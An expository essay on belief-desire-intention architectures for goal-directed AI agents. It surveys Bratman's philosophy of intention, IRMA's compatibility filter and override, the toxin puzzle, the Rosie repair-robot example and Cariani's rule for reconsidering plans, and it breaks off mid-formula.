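# Belief-Desire-Intention Architectures for Goal-Directed AI Agents

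## The problem that belief-desire-intention agents were designed to solve

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that pursues goals by keeping track of its beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it would like to bring about) and intentions (what it has settled on doing). Philosophers and computer scientists worked out the design in the 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to air traffic, space shuttle fault diagnosis, telecommunications networks and mobile robots. The mental terms are a convenience, and the design does not depend on whether the program has a mind. In a running system, a belief may be a row in a database and a desire may be the value of a variable.

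Most programs that pursue goals have some version of beliefs and desires. Belief-desire-intention agents also record intentions because the world keeps changing while they reason. A chess program can mostly ignore this problem because the pieces stay where they are while it calculates, but a program that schedules aircraft landings has to account for planes that keep moving.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) uses the example of a woman who decides to read a certain book today. With a few added details, her case illustrates the terms used to describe belief-desire-intention agents. Her *beliefs* are the information she acts on as true, such as that the bookshop has a copy and that the library closes early. Any of them may be false, and any may change. Her *desires* are the states of affairs she is disposed to bring about. She would like to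 read the book, paint the fence, and spend no money this week. Desires like these often conflict. A *goal* is a desire she has chosen to pursue. Her goals have to be consistent with each other, and she has to believe she can achieve them. If she has time either to read the book or to paint the fence, and she chooses the book, reading it becomes a goal and painting the fence remains a desire.

An *intention* is a goal or course of action to which she has committed herself. It persists and shapes what she thinks about next. Once she intends to read the book, she stops asking whether the fence would be a better use of the day and starts asking how to get a copy. Weighing the book against the fence was *deliberation*, which means comparing competing options to decide which to adopt. Working out whether to borrow the book or buy it is *means-end reasoning*, which means finding a way to reach an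 end that is already settled. Her *plan* is the course of action she has adopted, such as stopping at the bookshop on the way back from a lecture. Her *plan library* is the whole stock of recipes she knows, including those she isn't using today, such as how to reserve a library copy.

Not all writers use these terms this way. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, 2020) treats goals and desires as the same thing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) counts an agent's values among its desires. In most BDI programming languages, a "plan" is a recipe in the library, whereas Bratman and colleagues use the word only for something the agent has adopted.

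### Recompute, or run to the end

By the mid-1980s, two research traditions had each addressed part of the problem. Planning researchers in AI wrote programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal. Decision theorists studied how to weigh options against one another, but took the list of options as given. As Bratman and colleagues observed, neither tradition had accounted for how slowly real agents compute. A typical planner built its plan in advance, and its designers assumed that the starting situation would not change before execution. Even the replanning modules that programmers later added worked only if the world did not change while they ran. Under decision theory, the agent chose the option with the best expected result, with no allowance for the time the calculation takes.

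Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, made a similar criticism from the perspective of building robots. Someone driving to the airport can't decide in advance which lane to use or when to slow down, because the necessary information becomes available only during the drive. Planning systems at the time also finished planning before they acted, however long that took and however urgent the situation.

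The argument that this calls for a third kind of record got its standard form from Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents* (1995). Their running example is OASIS, an air traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system has to estimate when each arriving aircraft will land, put the arrivals in a good order, assign landing times to match, issue instructions, and check that the aircraft comply. Rao and Georgeff list six features of this kind of work:

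- The environment can develop in many different ways. Wind shifts unpredictably, and so do runway conditions and other traffic.
- The system has many possible actions at any moment. It can ask an aircraft to change speed, fly a longer or shorter path, or hold.
- It has many objectives, which may conflict. Landing flight QF001 at 19:00, landing QF003 at 19:01 and getting the most out of the runway may not all be possible.
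- The best action depends on the state of the environment, and not on the internal state of the computer.
- Sensing is local. Wind readings come from some aircraft, at some places and times, and no single reading gives the whole wind field.
- Computation and action are not much faster than the environment. The wind may turn while the program is still working out a landing order, or while the aircraft are flying to meet it.

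If the best action depends on the environment, and no single reading reveals the environment, then the program needs beliefs, a stored picture that it updates as readings come in. It also needs desires, which are its objectives and some measure of what each is worth. Rao and Georgeff allow that the program could generate objectives as needed instead of storing them. Georgeff later argued more strongly for storing them, in a panel discussion published as Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*. Conventional software, he said, runs each subroutine without storing its purpose. It therefore can't recover from a failure unless a programmer wrote the recovery in beforehand, whereas a person who misses a train can recover because they remember where they wanted to go.

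Given beliefs and desires, decision theory offers a way to choose. Picture the possible futures as a tree. Some branchings are choices open to the system and others are chance events in the environment. Each complete path carries a payoff, and each chance branch a probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average payoff of its possible outcomes *o*, weighted by how likely they are:

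EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent picks the action with the highest figure. In a world that waited, that would be the end of the matter.

The world can change while a program is calculating what to do, or later, while it is carrying out its choice. A faster, rougher calculation leaves less time for a change to occur before the program acts. If the world changes while the program is acting, decision theory requires a fresh calculation, whereas an ordinary computer program runs to the end without reassessing anything. Georgeff summarized the question as whether to "carry on regardless, or replan".

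Rao and Georgeff reject both answers. A program that carries on regardless will keep issuing landing times that the new wind has made impossible. Constant recalculation is also a problem, because each recalculation uses up time in which the agent could have acted, and the world can change again before it finishes.

Suppose that significant changes arrive at random, one every ten seconds on average, and that the program restarts its calculation each time one arrives. If a calculation takes *c* seconds and the average gap between changes is *T*, the program needs on average *T*(e^(*c*/*T*) − 1) seconds to complete one calculation without interruption. A two-second calculation therefore takes about 2.2 seconds on average, but a twenty-second calculation takes about 64 seconds, and a one-minute calculation takes more than an hour, during which the program does not act. The program could instead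 finish each calculation and ignore any changes that occur during it, but it would then act on an out-of-date answer.

The solution is to continue by default and reconsider only when something significant has changed. Rao and Georgeff conclude that the system must then store the result of its latest choice, which they call its intentions. A program that recomputes at every moment doesn't need this record because it is about to choose again, and a program that always runs to completion has its choice built into its current position in the code. But a program that continues unless something important happens needs its current choice in a form that it can check against new information and can drop or replace.

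In OASIS, the component that orders arrivals computes the best sequence it can and keeps it until all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can make its assigned time. Under decision theory, a shift in the wind would mean recalculating the entire sequence, but OASIS keeps its sequence as long as the aircraft can still meet their times. The drawback is that it won't look for a better sequence, even if one exists.

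The argument for intentions assumes, as Rao and Georgeff state, that the system can tell instantly whether a change is potentially significant. If this check took as long as recalculating, storing the choice would save no time. If computation is nearly instantaneous compared with changes in the world, the program can recalculate at every step with almost no delay, and this particular reason for having intentions disappears. Faster computers therefore weaken the case for intentions on any fixed task, though designers tend to use the extra speed for larger tasks and slower methods.

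The argument also does not show that a program needs a separate data structure for intentions. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that a system its designers describe in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a data structure for each. They still recommend separate structures, because these help when the system has to communicate with people or other programs, and because they expect such a system to be easier to build, maintain and verify. These are engineering reasons, and they could apply even to a program under no time pressure.

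### Where the design came from

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, set out a philosophical theory of human planning in which intentions are elements of partial plans and feed into further reasoning. His 1988 paper with David Israel and Martha Pollack, both at the research institute SRI International in California, used this theory to outline a machine architecture, usually called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture). Georgeff and Lansky, also at SRI, built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Bordini, El Fallah Seghrouchni and colleagues (2020), in *Agent programming in the cognitive era*, consider arguably the first implementation of the BDI model. PRS ran on a mobile robot named Flakey, which played the role of an astronaut's assistant. On its way to fetch a wrench, the robot might detect a malfunction light on one of the space station's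 jets, deal with the fault, and then go back for the wrench. PRS was followed by a successor, dMARS, and in 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a much simpler language with a precise definition of what every program in it does. Jason, now one of the most widely used BDI platforms, extends AgentSpeak(L). Two other platforms, JACK and Jadex, build on the general-purpose language Java, and JACK has had the most commercial use. Bordini and colleagues found that roboticists were still using PRS in 2020.

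### The design question

Pollack, who sat on the same panel as Georgeff, separated describing a program in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions from the more controversial step of accepting what she calls Bratman's Claim. The claim is that rational agents focus their reasoning on the intentions they already have and tend to skip full consideration of options that conflict with them. A designer can find the vocabulary useful and still reject the claim, and PRS can run programs of either sort. The more important question is whether a goal-directed AI system should be built with explicit commitments and explicit rules for reopening them.

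The oldest alternative is to maximise expected utility at every step. This may suit an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, but any real agent would have to recalculate endlessly.

Another is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might be in. The designer trains or calculates the policy in advance, so the agent has little left to work out when it acts. Simari and Parsons, in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, tested calculated policies against a BDI agent in Tileworld, a simulated grid that changes as the agent moves around it. The policies did consistently better in small worlds but not in large ones, where nobody could compute the best policy exactly. Simari and Parsons also give methods for extracting a set of intentions from a policy and vice versa, so the two designs are more closely related than they look. Training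 can produce policies for problems too large to solve exactly, but Bordini and colleagues object that learned policies are often opaque and lack formal guarantees of correctness.

The newest alternative is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with tools and a written memory. No fixed rule governs when it keeps a plan and when it drops one, and the old dilemma arises here too. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) treats a new plan as worth making only when its expected gain over the existing plan outweighs the computation, the delay and the damage from erratic replanning. The trade-off remains even in the paper's test environments, which pause while the model thinks, so that delay does no harm.

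Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers who build agents around machine learning increasingly treat notions like intention as unnecessary, which they think weakens the engineering of the whole system. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting the model draft plans while the program around it adopts, monitors and revises them under explicit rules.

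## What an intention adds to beliefs and desires

Belief-desire-intention programs record intentions separately from beliefs and desires, but one standard view in philosophy holds that an intention is nothing more than a desire combined with a belief. On this view, a woman who raises her arm intending to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will get her one. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman grants that this view is tempting for actions already under way, but he starts from intentions about the future, such as his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. He asks what role such an intention plays in a person's life that a wish to be home and a belief about flight times would not.

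### What changes when someone decides

The philosopher Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, describes someone who can see only one film today and has equally good reasons to see film A and film B. Nothing she believes or wants favors either, but if she keeps comparing them she will see neither. Suppose she decides on A. She hasn't learned anything new about A and doesn't want to see it any more than before, but she stops comparing the films. She now has to find out when A starts and how to get a ticket, and she can ignore the times for B. If A starts at eight, she turns down a friend's invitation to dinner at that time and, barring surprises, goes to the film.

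Ties like this one are a problem for theories that don't treat intention as a separate state. Donald Davidson held that an intention is an all-out judgment that an action is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out Bratman's objection. If the judgment means that A is better than every alternative, the filmgoer can't decide on either film, because she doesn't believe either is better. If it means only that nothing is better than A, she judges the same of B, so she intends to see both films while knowing that she can see only one. The idea that an intention is a person's strongest desire has the same problem, since in a tie either no desire is strongest or two are. Even without a tie, someone may want the cake more than anything else on the menu and not yet have decided to order it.

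Once Bratman has decided to fly on Sunday, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he already plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out. (The next section explains how a program rules out options this way.) He then weighs speed and convenience against cost for the two options that fit his plans, a cab and a bus. His intention to fly determines which options he compares, but it isn't one of the factors he weighs in comparing them. Bratman calls considerations of this kind "framework reasons".

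Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance what to do later. The first is that thinking takes time, as Rao and Georgeff also argued for their air traffic system. The second is coordination. Bratman's wife can arrange to meet him because she can count on his being on that flight, and he can justify the sacrifices that the early stages of a book demand only if he expects to keep writing it. This second reason matters for machines because faster hardware would not remove it. A landing scheduler that could recompute everything instantly, and did so with every gust of wind, would still inconvenience a pilot who had already slowed down to meet the last landing time it issued. The scheduler could instead take that disruption into account in each calculation, but it would then need a good model of everybody who relies on it.

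### Consistency, coherence and stability

Bratman's later essay *Rational Planning Agency* names three norms that govern plans: consistency, means-end coherence and stability.

Consistency requires a person's plans to fit with each other and with the person's beliefs. Someone who plans to take the three o'clock limousine and also to meet a friend at three will either waste the fare or let down the friend.

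A harder case is someone who applies for two jobs that start on the same day, hoping to get one of them. On Bratman's account, she breaks no norm, because she intends only to *try* for each job. The philosopher Hugh McCann thinks this adds states of mind unnecessarily. He finds it simpler to accept that she intends to get both jobs, and that other considerations can outweigh the pressure to be consistent. A programmer has to choose between storing the two attempts as intentions and allowing stored intentions to conflict.

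Means-end coherence requires people to fill in their plans in time. Plans can stay partial as long as nothing depends on the missing part, so on Friday Bratman doesn't yet have to choose between the cab and the bus. If he still hasn't chosen by Sunday evening, he misses the plane, even though the plans he has are consistent with one another.

Stability requires people not to keep reopening settled decisions. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and he has no common scale on which to compare the two. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision makes sense given what he values, but if he keeps switching, he will neither look after his mother nor fight. His plans are consistent and coherent at any given moment,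 so the other two norms don't rule out this switching.

Bratman thinks an intention can keep some weight when the facts turn out differently than expected, whereas Davidson compared it to an interim report, which then carries none. A person who learns that the plan is now impossible has to reconsider, and a person who learns of one more point in its favor doesn't, but other cases fall in between. Suppose someone on the way to the theater discovers that a string quartet is playing nearby. If he reflected, he would choose the quartet and enjoy it more, by 5 units on some scale. But the reflection itself would set him back 8 units, because a friend is waiting inside, he has booked a table next door, and the curtain goes up in five minutes. He does better to walk into the theater without reconsidering. So it can be reasonable for him to act on an intention that he would reasonably have dropped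 if he had stopped to think about it, and Bratman considers this result central to commitment.

Nobody can do that sum every time, since doing it is itself a kind of reconsidering. People rely instead on what Bratman calls habits of reconsideration, a mostly automatic sense of which news is reason to reconsider a plan. He assesses these habits by how well he expects them to satisfy a person's rational desires over the long run, including through their effect on other people's willingness to make plans with that person.

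### Attempts to reduce intentions to something simpler

David Velleman and Michael Ridge have argued that intentions consist of beliefs and desires. They can grant that the intention to see film A differs from any single desire, but it might still be a combination, such as a desire to see A together with a desire to stop thinking about which film to see.

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani doesn't concede that reductionists are right, but he thinks that whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires has little or no importance for someone designing an artificial agent. Intentions and mere desires plausibly play different roles in the architecture, which justifies treating them differently whatever they consist of. That seems correct. If the reductionists were right, a programmer could store an intention as a desire with a flag meaning "closed", and the program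 would behave just as before.

Cognitivists about practical reason would keep intentions but trace the norms on them to norms on belief. Many philosophers hold that a person who intends to do something believes that she will do it. If so, her intentions ought to be consistent because her beliefs ought to be. Means-end coherence seems to follow as well. A man who intends to catch a flight believes that he will catch it. If he also believes that he can catch it only by taking a cab, but has no view about whether he'll take one, he has failed to draw an obvious conclusion from his own beliefs.

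Bratman replies that this explains the wrong thing. The man could make his beliefs coherent by coming to believe that he will take a cab, and still be standing in the hotel lobby. He has to *decide* to take one, and norms on belief don't explain why. A landing scheduler built on cognitivist lines might have a similar fault, because it could correctly forecast that the runway will be clear at 19:00 without having issued any instruction to clear it. Velleman offers a partial answer, which is that people have a general desire to know what they are doing, and this desire moves them to do what they expect to do. Bratman objects that a person who expects to trip over a step would then be just as strongly motivated to trip.

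### Whether deciding on something gives a reason to do it

Raz points out that a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim merely by making the killing his goal. Bratman accepts the general point and calls the mistake of thinking otherwise bootstrapping. If a decision added a reason in its own favor, a bad decision could add enough reason to make itself a good one. Yet a murderer who sets out to poison someone and never gets around to buying the poison is irrational in the same way as someone who neglects a necessary step toward a worthy goal. If his goal gave him no reason to buy the poison, it is hard to say what he has done wrong.

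Raz argues that people have reason to take steps toward anything worth doing, whether or not they have adopted it as a goal. A mother who cares only about her career still has reason to buy food for her two-year-old. In the case of the two films, a person who decides on A will buy a ticket for A, and the ticket gives her a better reason to see A. If she buys a ticket for B by mistake, she has reason to change her mind. The intention itself seems to add nothing to her reasons. Raz and Niko Kolodny conclude that the special requirements of consistency and coherence are a myth, and that there is no reason to obey them for their own sake.

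Bratman at first defended the norms on practical grounds, arguing that people who follow them get more of what they want over the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for this defense. If the benefits of the general practice count as reasons for each act that falls under it, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they don't, people have good reason to cultivate a pattern of thought that is sometimes irrational.

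Bratman's later reply has two parts. First, he adopts John Broome's idea that the norm forbids the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending that means. The murderer can escape this combination by giving up the murder, so the norm never requires him to buy poison. Second, in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman argues that people normally do have a reason to conform in the particular case, because conforming is part of governing their own lives. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. The first part of the reply applies directly to software. When a program can't find acceptable means to a goal, it should be able to restore coherence by dropping the goal. If its code only allows it to keep adding means, it must either adopt an unacceptable one or remain incoherent.

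### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 Gregory Kavka published a case in which the reasons for having an intention are entirely separate from the reasons for acting on it. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, quotes Kavka's statement of it. A billionaire offers someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will determine whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind after she receives the money.

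The money is harder to win than it looks. By the afternoon she will either have the million or not, and drinking can't affect which, so she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. She knows this at midnight, and she can't intend to do something she is sure she won't do. Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention and therefore can't win the money, as Levy recounts in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009).

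The puzzle would disappear if decisions could create reasons, because deciding at midnight would then give her a reason to drink in the afternoon. The puzzle also challenges the idea that intentions should be stable. Nothing that happens overnight surprises her, so she has none of the usual grounds for reconsidering, yet it seems crazy not to.

David Gauthier (1994) thinks she should drink. *Assure and Threaten* begins with two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen next week and the other's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he gains nothing by returning it. He is also a poor liar. If he chooses each action by its consequences from that point on, his neighbor can foresee that he won't reciprocate, and they each harvest alone.

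Gauthier argues that the farmer has applied the wrong test. In his view, people should judge a way of deliberating by everything it leads to, including the offers it lets them make. It is therefore rational to keep a commitment if doing so leaves a person better off than never having made it. The farmer who returns the help meets this condition because he is still better off than if he had harvested alone. The woman who drinks the toxin meets it too, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither.

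Gauthier thinks it would be crazy to have a character that kept her from drinking, and he offers a comparison to those who find this view absurd. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of intention if the agent spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that delivers the toxin in the morning. For a million dollars that would surely be worth it. Deciding to drink would achieve the same result and spare her the bad night. The obvious reply is that the straps remove the later choice, whereas a decision leaves her free to choose again, and the second choice is the one that needs defending. Gauthier answers that on his opponents' theory rational people have to work around their own rationality to get what they want, and he takes this as a sign that the theory is wrong.

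Edward McClennen reaches the same verdict starting from Bratman's own theory. He alters the story so that the machine also checks whether she would go through with the plan. He recommends being a "resolute chooser", someone who sticks to a plan when a general policy of doing so brings better results. Bratman justifies habits of not reconsidering partly by the benefits of coordination, including coordination between a person's earlier and later selves. McClennen says the toxin case is such a coordination problem, because tonight's self needs tomorrow's self to cooperate, and a habit of not reconsidering would secure the million.

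Bratman does not follow him, because of an objection J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. Suppose that a rule of keeping promises is justified by its good results, but that in one odd case breaking a promise to a dying man on a desert island would clearly have better results. Smart said that someone who keeps the promise only because of the rule is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman therefore holds that habits can justify not reconsidering in the many cases where a person doesn't notice, or can't easily tell, that she would do better to think again. But when this is obvious, as it is on the afternoon of the toxin, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment, she has to reconsider.

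Temptation can also make a change of plan look obviously right. Someone with an exam in the morning decides to stop watching television at eleven, and at eleven one more episode seems clearly better. Bratman took up both kinds of case in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999). In *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts describes the two theories Bratman was trying to replace, resolution and sophistication. Under resolution, people can't revise a plan even when their ranking of the options has changed. Under sophistication, people always act on their current ranking, so the theory can't explain why they should sometimes stick to the plan instead.

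Under Bratman's alternative, the no-regret condition, people should look ahead to when the plan is over and stick with it if they would then be glad to have followed it and would regret having given it up. The student will be glad to have gone to bed, while the woman who drank the toxin will wish she had poured it away.

He and Gauthier therefore disagree about what to compare. Gauthier compares keeping the plan with never having made it, and by that comparison the drinker is a million dollars better off. Bratman compares keeping the plan with abandoning it at the last moment, which would spare the drinker a day's illness. Both tests have drawbacks. People who pass Bratman's test will never get the billionaire's money, and the farmer who has retired to Florida would seem to have no regrets about cheating his neighbor. (Bratman sets aside cases that involve promises.) Gauthier's test requires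 people to make themselves ill even though drinking the toxin gains them nothing.

Hinchman, who shares Bratman's interest in commitment, gives a counterexample to the no-regret condition in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) and argues that the condition should rest on whether people can trust themselves over time. According to Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017), Bratman first defended the condition by stressing the practical need for stable intentions and later appealed to a broader account of what makes an action the agent's own.

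### Why machines may need a different standard

Smart's objection applies to people who ask for a justification of both the rule and the act. At the end of his 1992 essay, Bratman notes that the designers of a planning program aren't in this position. They can work out which strategy of reconsideration gives close to the best long-run results and build it in. The program then follows the strategy, so nobody has to ignore an obviously better result while believing that the point of a rule is its good results. He conjectures that designers may judge a machine's habits of reconsideration purely by their consequences, with no exception for obvious cases, even though this would be the wrong standard for a reflective person.

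If he is right, several of the disputes above turn into engineering questions. Designers would give a planner an escape clause, telling it to reconsider whenever it would obviously do better to, only if planners with the clause performed better than planners without it. Bratman allows that McClennen's resolute choice might perform best in some range of cases, and if so, the right artificial planner would drink the toxin. The toxin scenario is less fanciful for software than for people, because other parties can sometimes read a program's code before they deal with it, which is close to having Kavka's brain scanner. A program that visibly keeps its commitments could then get offers that a more flexible one could not.

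The conjecture assumes that the designers justify the rules and the machine only follows them. That was a fair description of planning programs in 1992, but it fits language-model agents less well, because they can read their rules and reason about whether those rules make sense in a particular case. An agent that does both is close to what Bratman means by a reflective agent, and its designers could face Smart's problem after all.

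## How existing plans filter new options

Bratman ruled out the afternoon limousine without comparing it with the cab and the bus, because it clashed with a plan he already had. Bratman and colleagues built IRMA, their 1988 design for a planning program, around this way of ruling out options. They specify which components the program needs and what passes between them, but leave the inner workings of most components to later researchers.

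### From option to intention

An IRMA program stores its beliefs, its desires, a plan library, and the intentions it has adopted, which are grouped into plans. Two components generate new options.

The *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to fill gaps in existing plans. IRMA programs leave these gaps on purpose because the world may change before the details matter. For a plan to read a certain book, the reasoner might propose going to the bookshop and going to the library.

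When changes in the world alter the program's beliefs, the *opportunity analyser* proposes options that may be unrelated to any existing intention. Some are chances to satisfy a desire, and others are ways to avoid a threat.

Options from both components go to the *compatibility filter*, which tests whether the program could carry out each one along with everything it already plans to do. Options that pass go on to deliberation, where the program weighs competing options, such as the bookshop and the library, and adopts the winner as an intention. The filter tests later options against that intention too, so each decision leaves the program with less to consider.

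The more details of a plan a program has filled in, the more options the plan rules out. Suppose someone is considering spending all her cash at lunch. That is incompatible with a plan to buy a book later with cash, but compatible with a plan that leaves the payment method open, because she can use a card. A program that fills in details early therefore deliberates less, but it shuts out options that a vaguer plan would have allowed.

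A program with only this filter could drop a plan that had become impossible, but it could never give one up for something better. IRMA therefore includes a *filter override*, which runs alongside the first test and lists the conditions under which an incompatible option is important enough to consider anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the program suspends the conflicting intention and deliberates between the two. Otherwise, it discards the incompatible option without deliberating.

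An override lets an agent reconsider its plan but doesn't require it to change the plan. In an example from Cariani, someone has booked a train and a hotel to see a Broadway musical, and then a favorite artist announces a show in Washington. The override puts the concert back among the options. The person may still choose the musical, and has to cancel the hotel only if they don't.

### Why filtering has to be cheap

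The filter and the override are there to save deliberation, so they have to cost less than the deliberation they prevent. Suppose that a program receives 100 options an hour, that it takes ten seconds to deliberate about each one, and that ten of the 100 get through. Without any filtering, the program would spend 1,000 seconds an hour deliberating. If testing an option takes a tenth of a second, the total falls to 110 seconds. If testing takes nine seconds, the total is back to 1,000. In general, filtering saves time only if

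*f* < (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *f* is the time needed to test an option, *d* is the time needed to deliberate about one, and *p* is the share of options that get through.

Fully checking an option against every plan and belief could easily take too long. Bratman and colleagues suggest two ways around this. One is to look only for conflicts that a program can detect quickly. For example, the filter might compare only times and places, and rule out an option that overlaps with something the program already intends to do. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for many such cases. The other way is to accept a filter that makes mistakes. A *leaky* filter lets through some options that conflict with existing plans, and a *clogged* filter blocks some that don't.

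A filter that passes options that conflict with existing plans does different damage from one that blocks compatible options. As an example of the first error, suppose a repair robot has one spare part, plans to use it at ten o'clock, and has a filter that compares only times. An option to use the same part on another machine at noon will pass because the times don't overlap. The robot then wastes time deliberating about an option it should have ignored, and if deliberation also misses the conflict, it commits the same part to two jobs.

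Suppose the filter allows for travel time by blocking any job that starts within half an hour of another. It will block even a five-minute job in the next room, and the robot will have no record of the missed opportunity. The override may let the job through, but the robot will then reconsider an intention that the job didn't conflict with.

An agent that computes quickly has less need for a filter, and for intentions in general. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette pointed this out when they tested an IRMA program in 1990. Cariani agrees, but thinks that considering only problems that fast computation can handle gives a narrow view of planning. Someone deciding how to finish a half-written script, for example, has an open-ended range of options.

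### Rosie the repair robot

Bratman and colleagues use Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment, to show how an override can work well or badly. Rosie's first job of the day is a terminal with a faulty display. The robot believes that cathode-ray tubes, the picture tubes in older screens, burn out regularly, so it assumes that this one has and sets off with a replacement. When it arrives, it discovers another option that conflicts with its intention to install the new tube. The paper describes six versions of what happens next.

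In three of them the new option triggers an override, so Rosie stops to reconsider. Bratman and colleagues call this being cautious.

- The only problem is that the contrast is turned off. Rosie drops the plan to replace the tube and turns up the contrast, which is so much cheaper that it easily justifies the time spent reconsidering.
- The old tube turns out to be repairable. Rosie works through a complicated comparison and decides on the repair, which is slightly better. But the robot would have done better still to install the new tube at once and move on to its next job.
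- The old tube is repairable but so old that it would probably break down again soon. Rosie makes the same comparison, decides to replace the tube after all, and has gained nothing by reconsidering.

In the other three versions, Rosie finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind at the terminal. The spare doesn't trigger an override, so Rosie installs the tube it brought. Bratman and colleagues call this behavior bold.

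- The spare is worse than the tube Rosie brought, so ignoring it costs nothing.
- The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would have been easy and would hardly have interfered with Rosie's other work. The robot should have compared them.
- The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would have kept Rosie from important work. The robot was right not to compare them, even though it installed the inferior tube.

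| What Rosie finds | Does the option trigger an override? | Does deliberation change the plan, or would it have? | Is deliberation worth its cost, or would it have been? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast turned off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repairable tube | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repairable tube, but very old | Yes | No | No |
| Worse spare | No | No | No |
| Slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Yes | Yes |
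| Slightly better spare, important work waiting | No | Yes | No |

The override has worked well wherever the answers in the second and fourth columns match, as they do for the contrast, the worse spare, and the better spare that Rosie was too busy to examine.

An engineer reading the repair log might well mistake that last case for a fault, because Rosie installed an inferior tube with a better one within reach. It would be a fault if Rosie had little else to do. To judge the choice correctly, the engineer would have to know what other tasks the robot had at the time.

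Rosie also needs an override to turn up the contrast only because it chose a method before it saw the terminal. If it had planned just to fix the display, turning up the contrast would have been compatible with its plan. But with that vaguer plan, it might have arrived without a tube.

### Why every override makes mistakes

An ideal override would send an incompatible option to deliberation exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change of plan. Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture can guarantee this. The program would need the result of its deliberation in advance, and in general it can get that result only by deliberating.

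They also point out that if the override let incompatible options through only when those options deserved to win, deliberation would be unnecessary, because the program could adopt each one immediately. Cariani makes the same point about an override that perfectly predicts the results of deliberation.

Designers can still choose which mistakes they prefer. If tubes are very expensive, it makes sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever it finds another way to fix the display, although it will waste some time on very old tubes. A stricter rule would waste less time but miss some repairs that would have saved an expensive tube. If one tube is much like another, it makes sense for Rosie to ignore spares, although it will occasionally pass up a better one that it could have checked quickly.

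A more informative test could reduce both kinds of mistake. For instance, Rosie might read the date of manufacture on the old tube before deciding whether to consider a repair. But the robot has to run each additional check on many options it won't adopt, and with enough checks the override becomes as slow as deliberation.

The best setting also depends on how fast the world changes. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, found in simulations that as changes became more frequent, the benefit of sticking to plans first grew and then shrank, as missed opportunities did more harm. An override is therefore hard to judge by any single decision. The natural standard is how well the rule performs over the long run, which Bratman conjectured might suit planning programs.

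In a footnote, Bratman and colleagues suggest that the agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising its thresholds if it spent too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowering them if it noticed too many missed opportunities. However, the agent can observe fruitless deliberation much more easily than missed opportunities. The robot Rosie can count the times it reconsidered and kept its plan, but it has no record of how good the discarded options were. If it learned only from what it could count, it would keep raising its thresholds and become increasingly bold. One remedy would be to use idle time to deliberate about a random sample of discarded options.

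### Cariani's rule for reopening a question

The 1988 paper does not specify what the override conditions should be. Pollack and Ringuette used a simple one in their simulation, where the agent earned points for reaching targets. The agent reconsidered when a new target was worth more than the current one by at least a set margin. Cariani wants a rule that also works for tasks without a score.

An obvious way to generalize the points rule is to replace points with overall desirability, meaning how much the agent wants an option once it has taken everything into account. The agent would reconsider when

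*D*(alternative) − *D*(current intention) > τ

where *D* is overall desirability and τ (the Greek letter tau) is a threshold. Cariani rejects this rule mainly because it makes the override almost as expensive as deliberation. He assumes that deliberation itself works by comparing how desirable the options are. If so, an agent that applied this rule would have to do most of the work of deliberating in order to find out whether to deliberate. Points were also free to read off in the simulation, whereas overall desirability usually isn't. To know how desirable it is to repair a tube, Rosie would have to consider the parts, the labor, the age of the tube and the jobs still waiting, and then weigh them against each other.

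A program could instead use a rough estimate of desirability, as some later models do. These models treat whether to deliberate as a decision in its own right, an approach called metareasoning. Cariani examines one such model and concludes that its estimates amount to a basic test of the agent's surroundings, which he would rather choose directly.

His own rule compares options one feature at a time. He calls the features that make an option more or less desirable its *determinants*, and the override uses only the *known* determinants, those that the agent can assess at little or no cost. A reliable estimate is good enough. As Cariani formulates it, the agent should reconsider if, for at least one known determinant *i*,

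*dᵢ*(alternative) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > τ*ᵢ*

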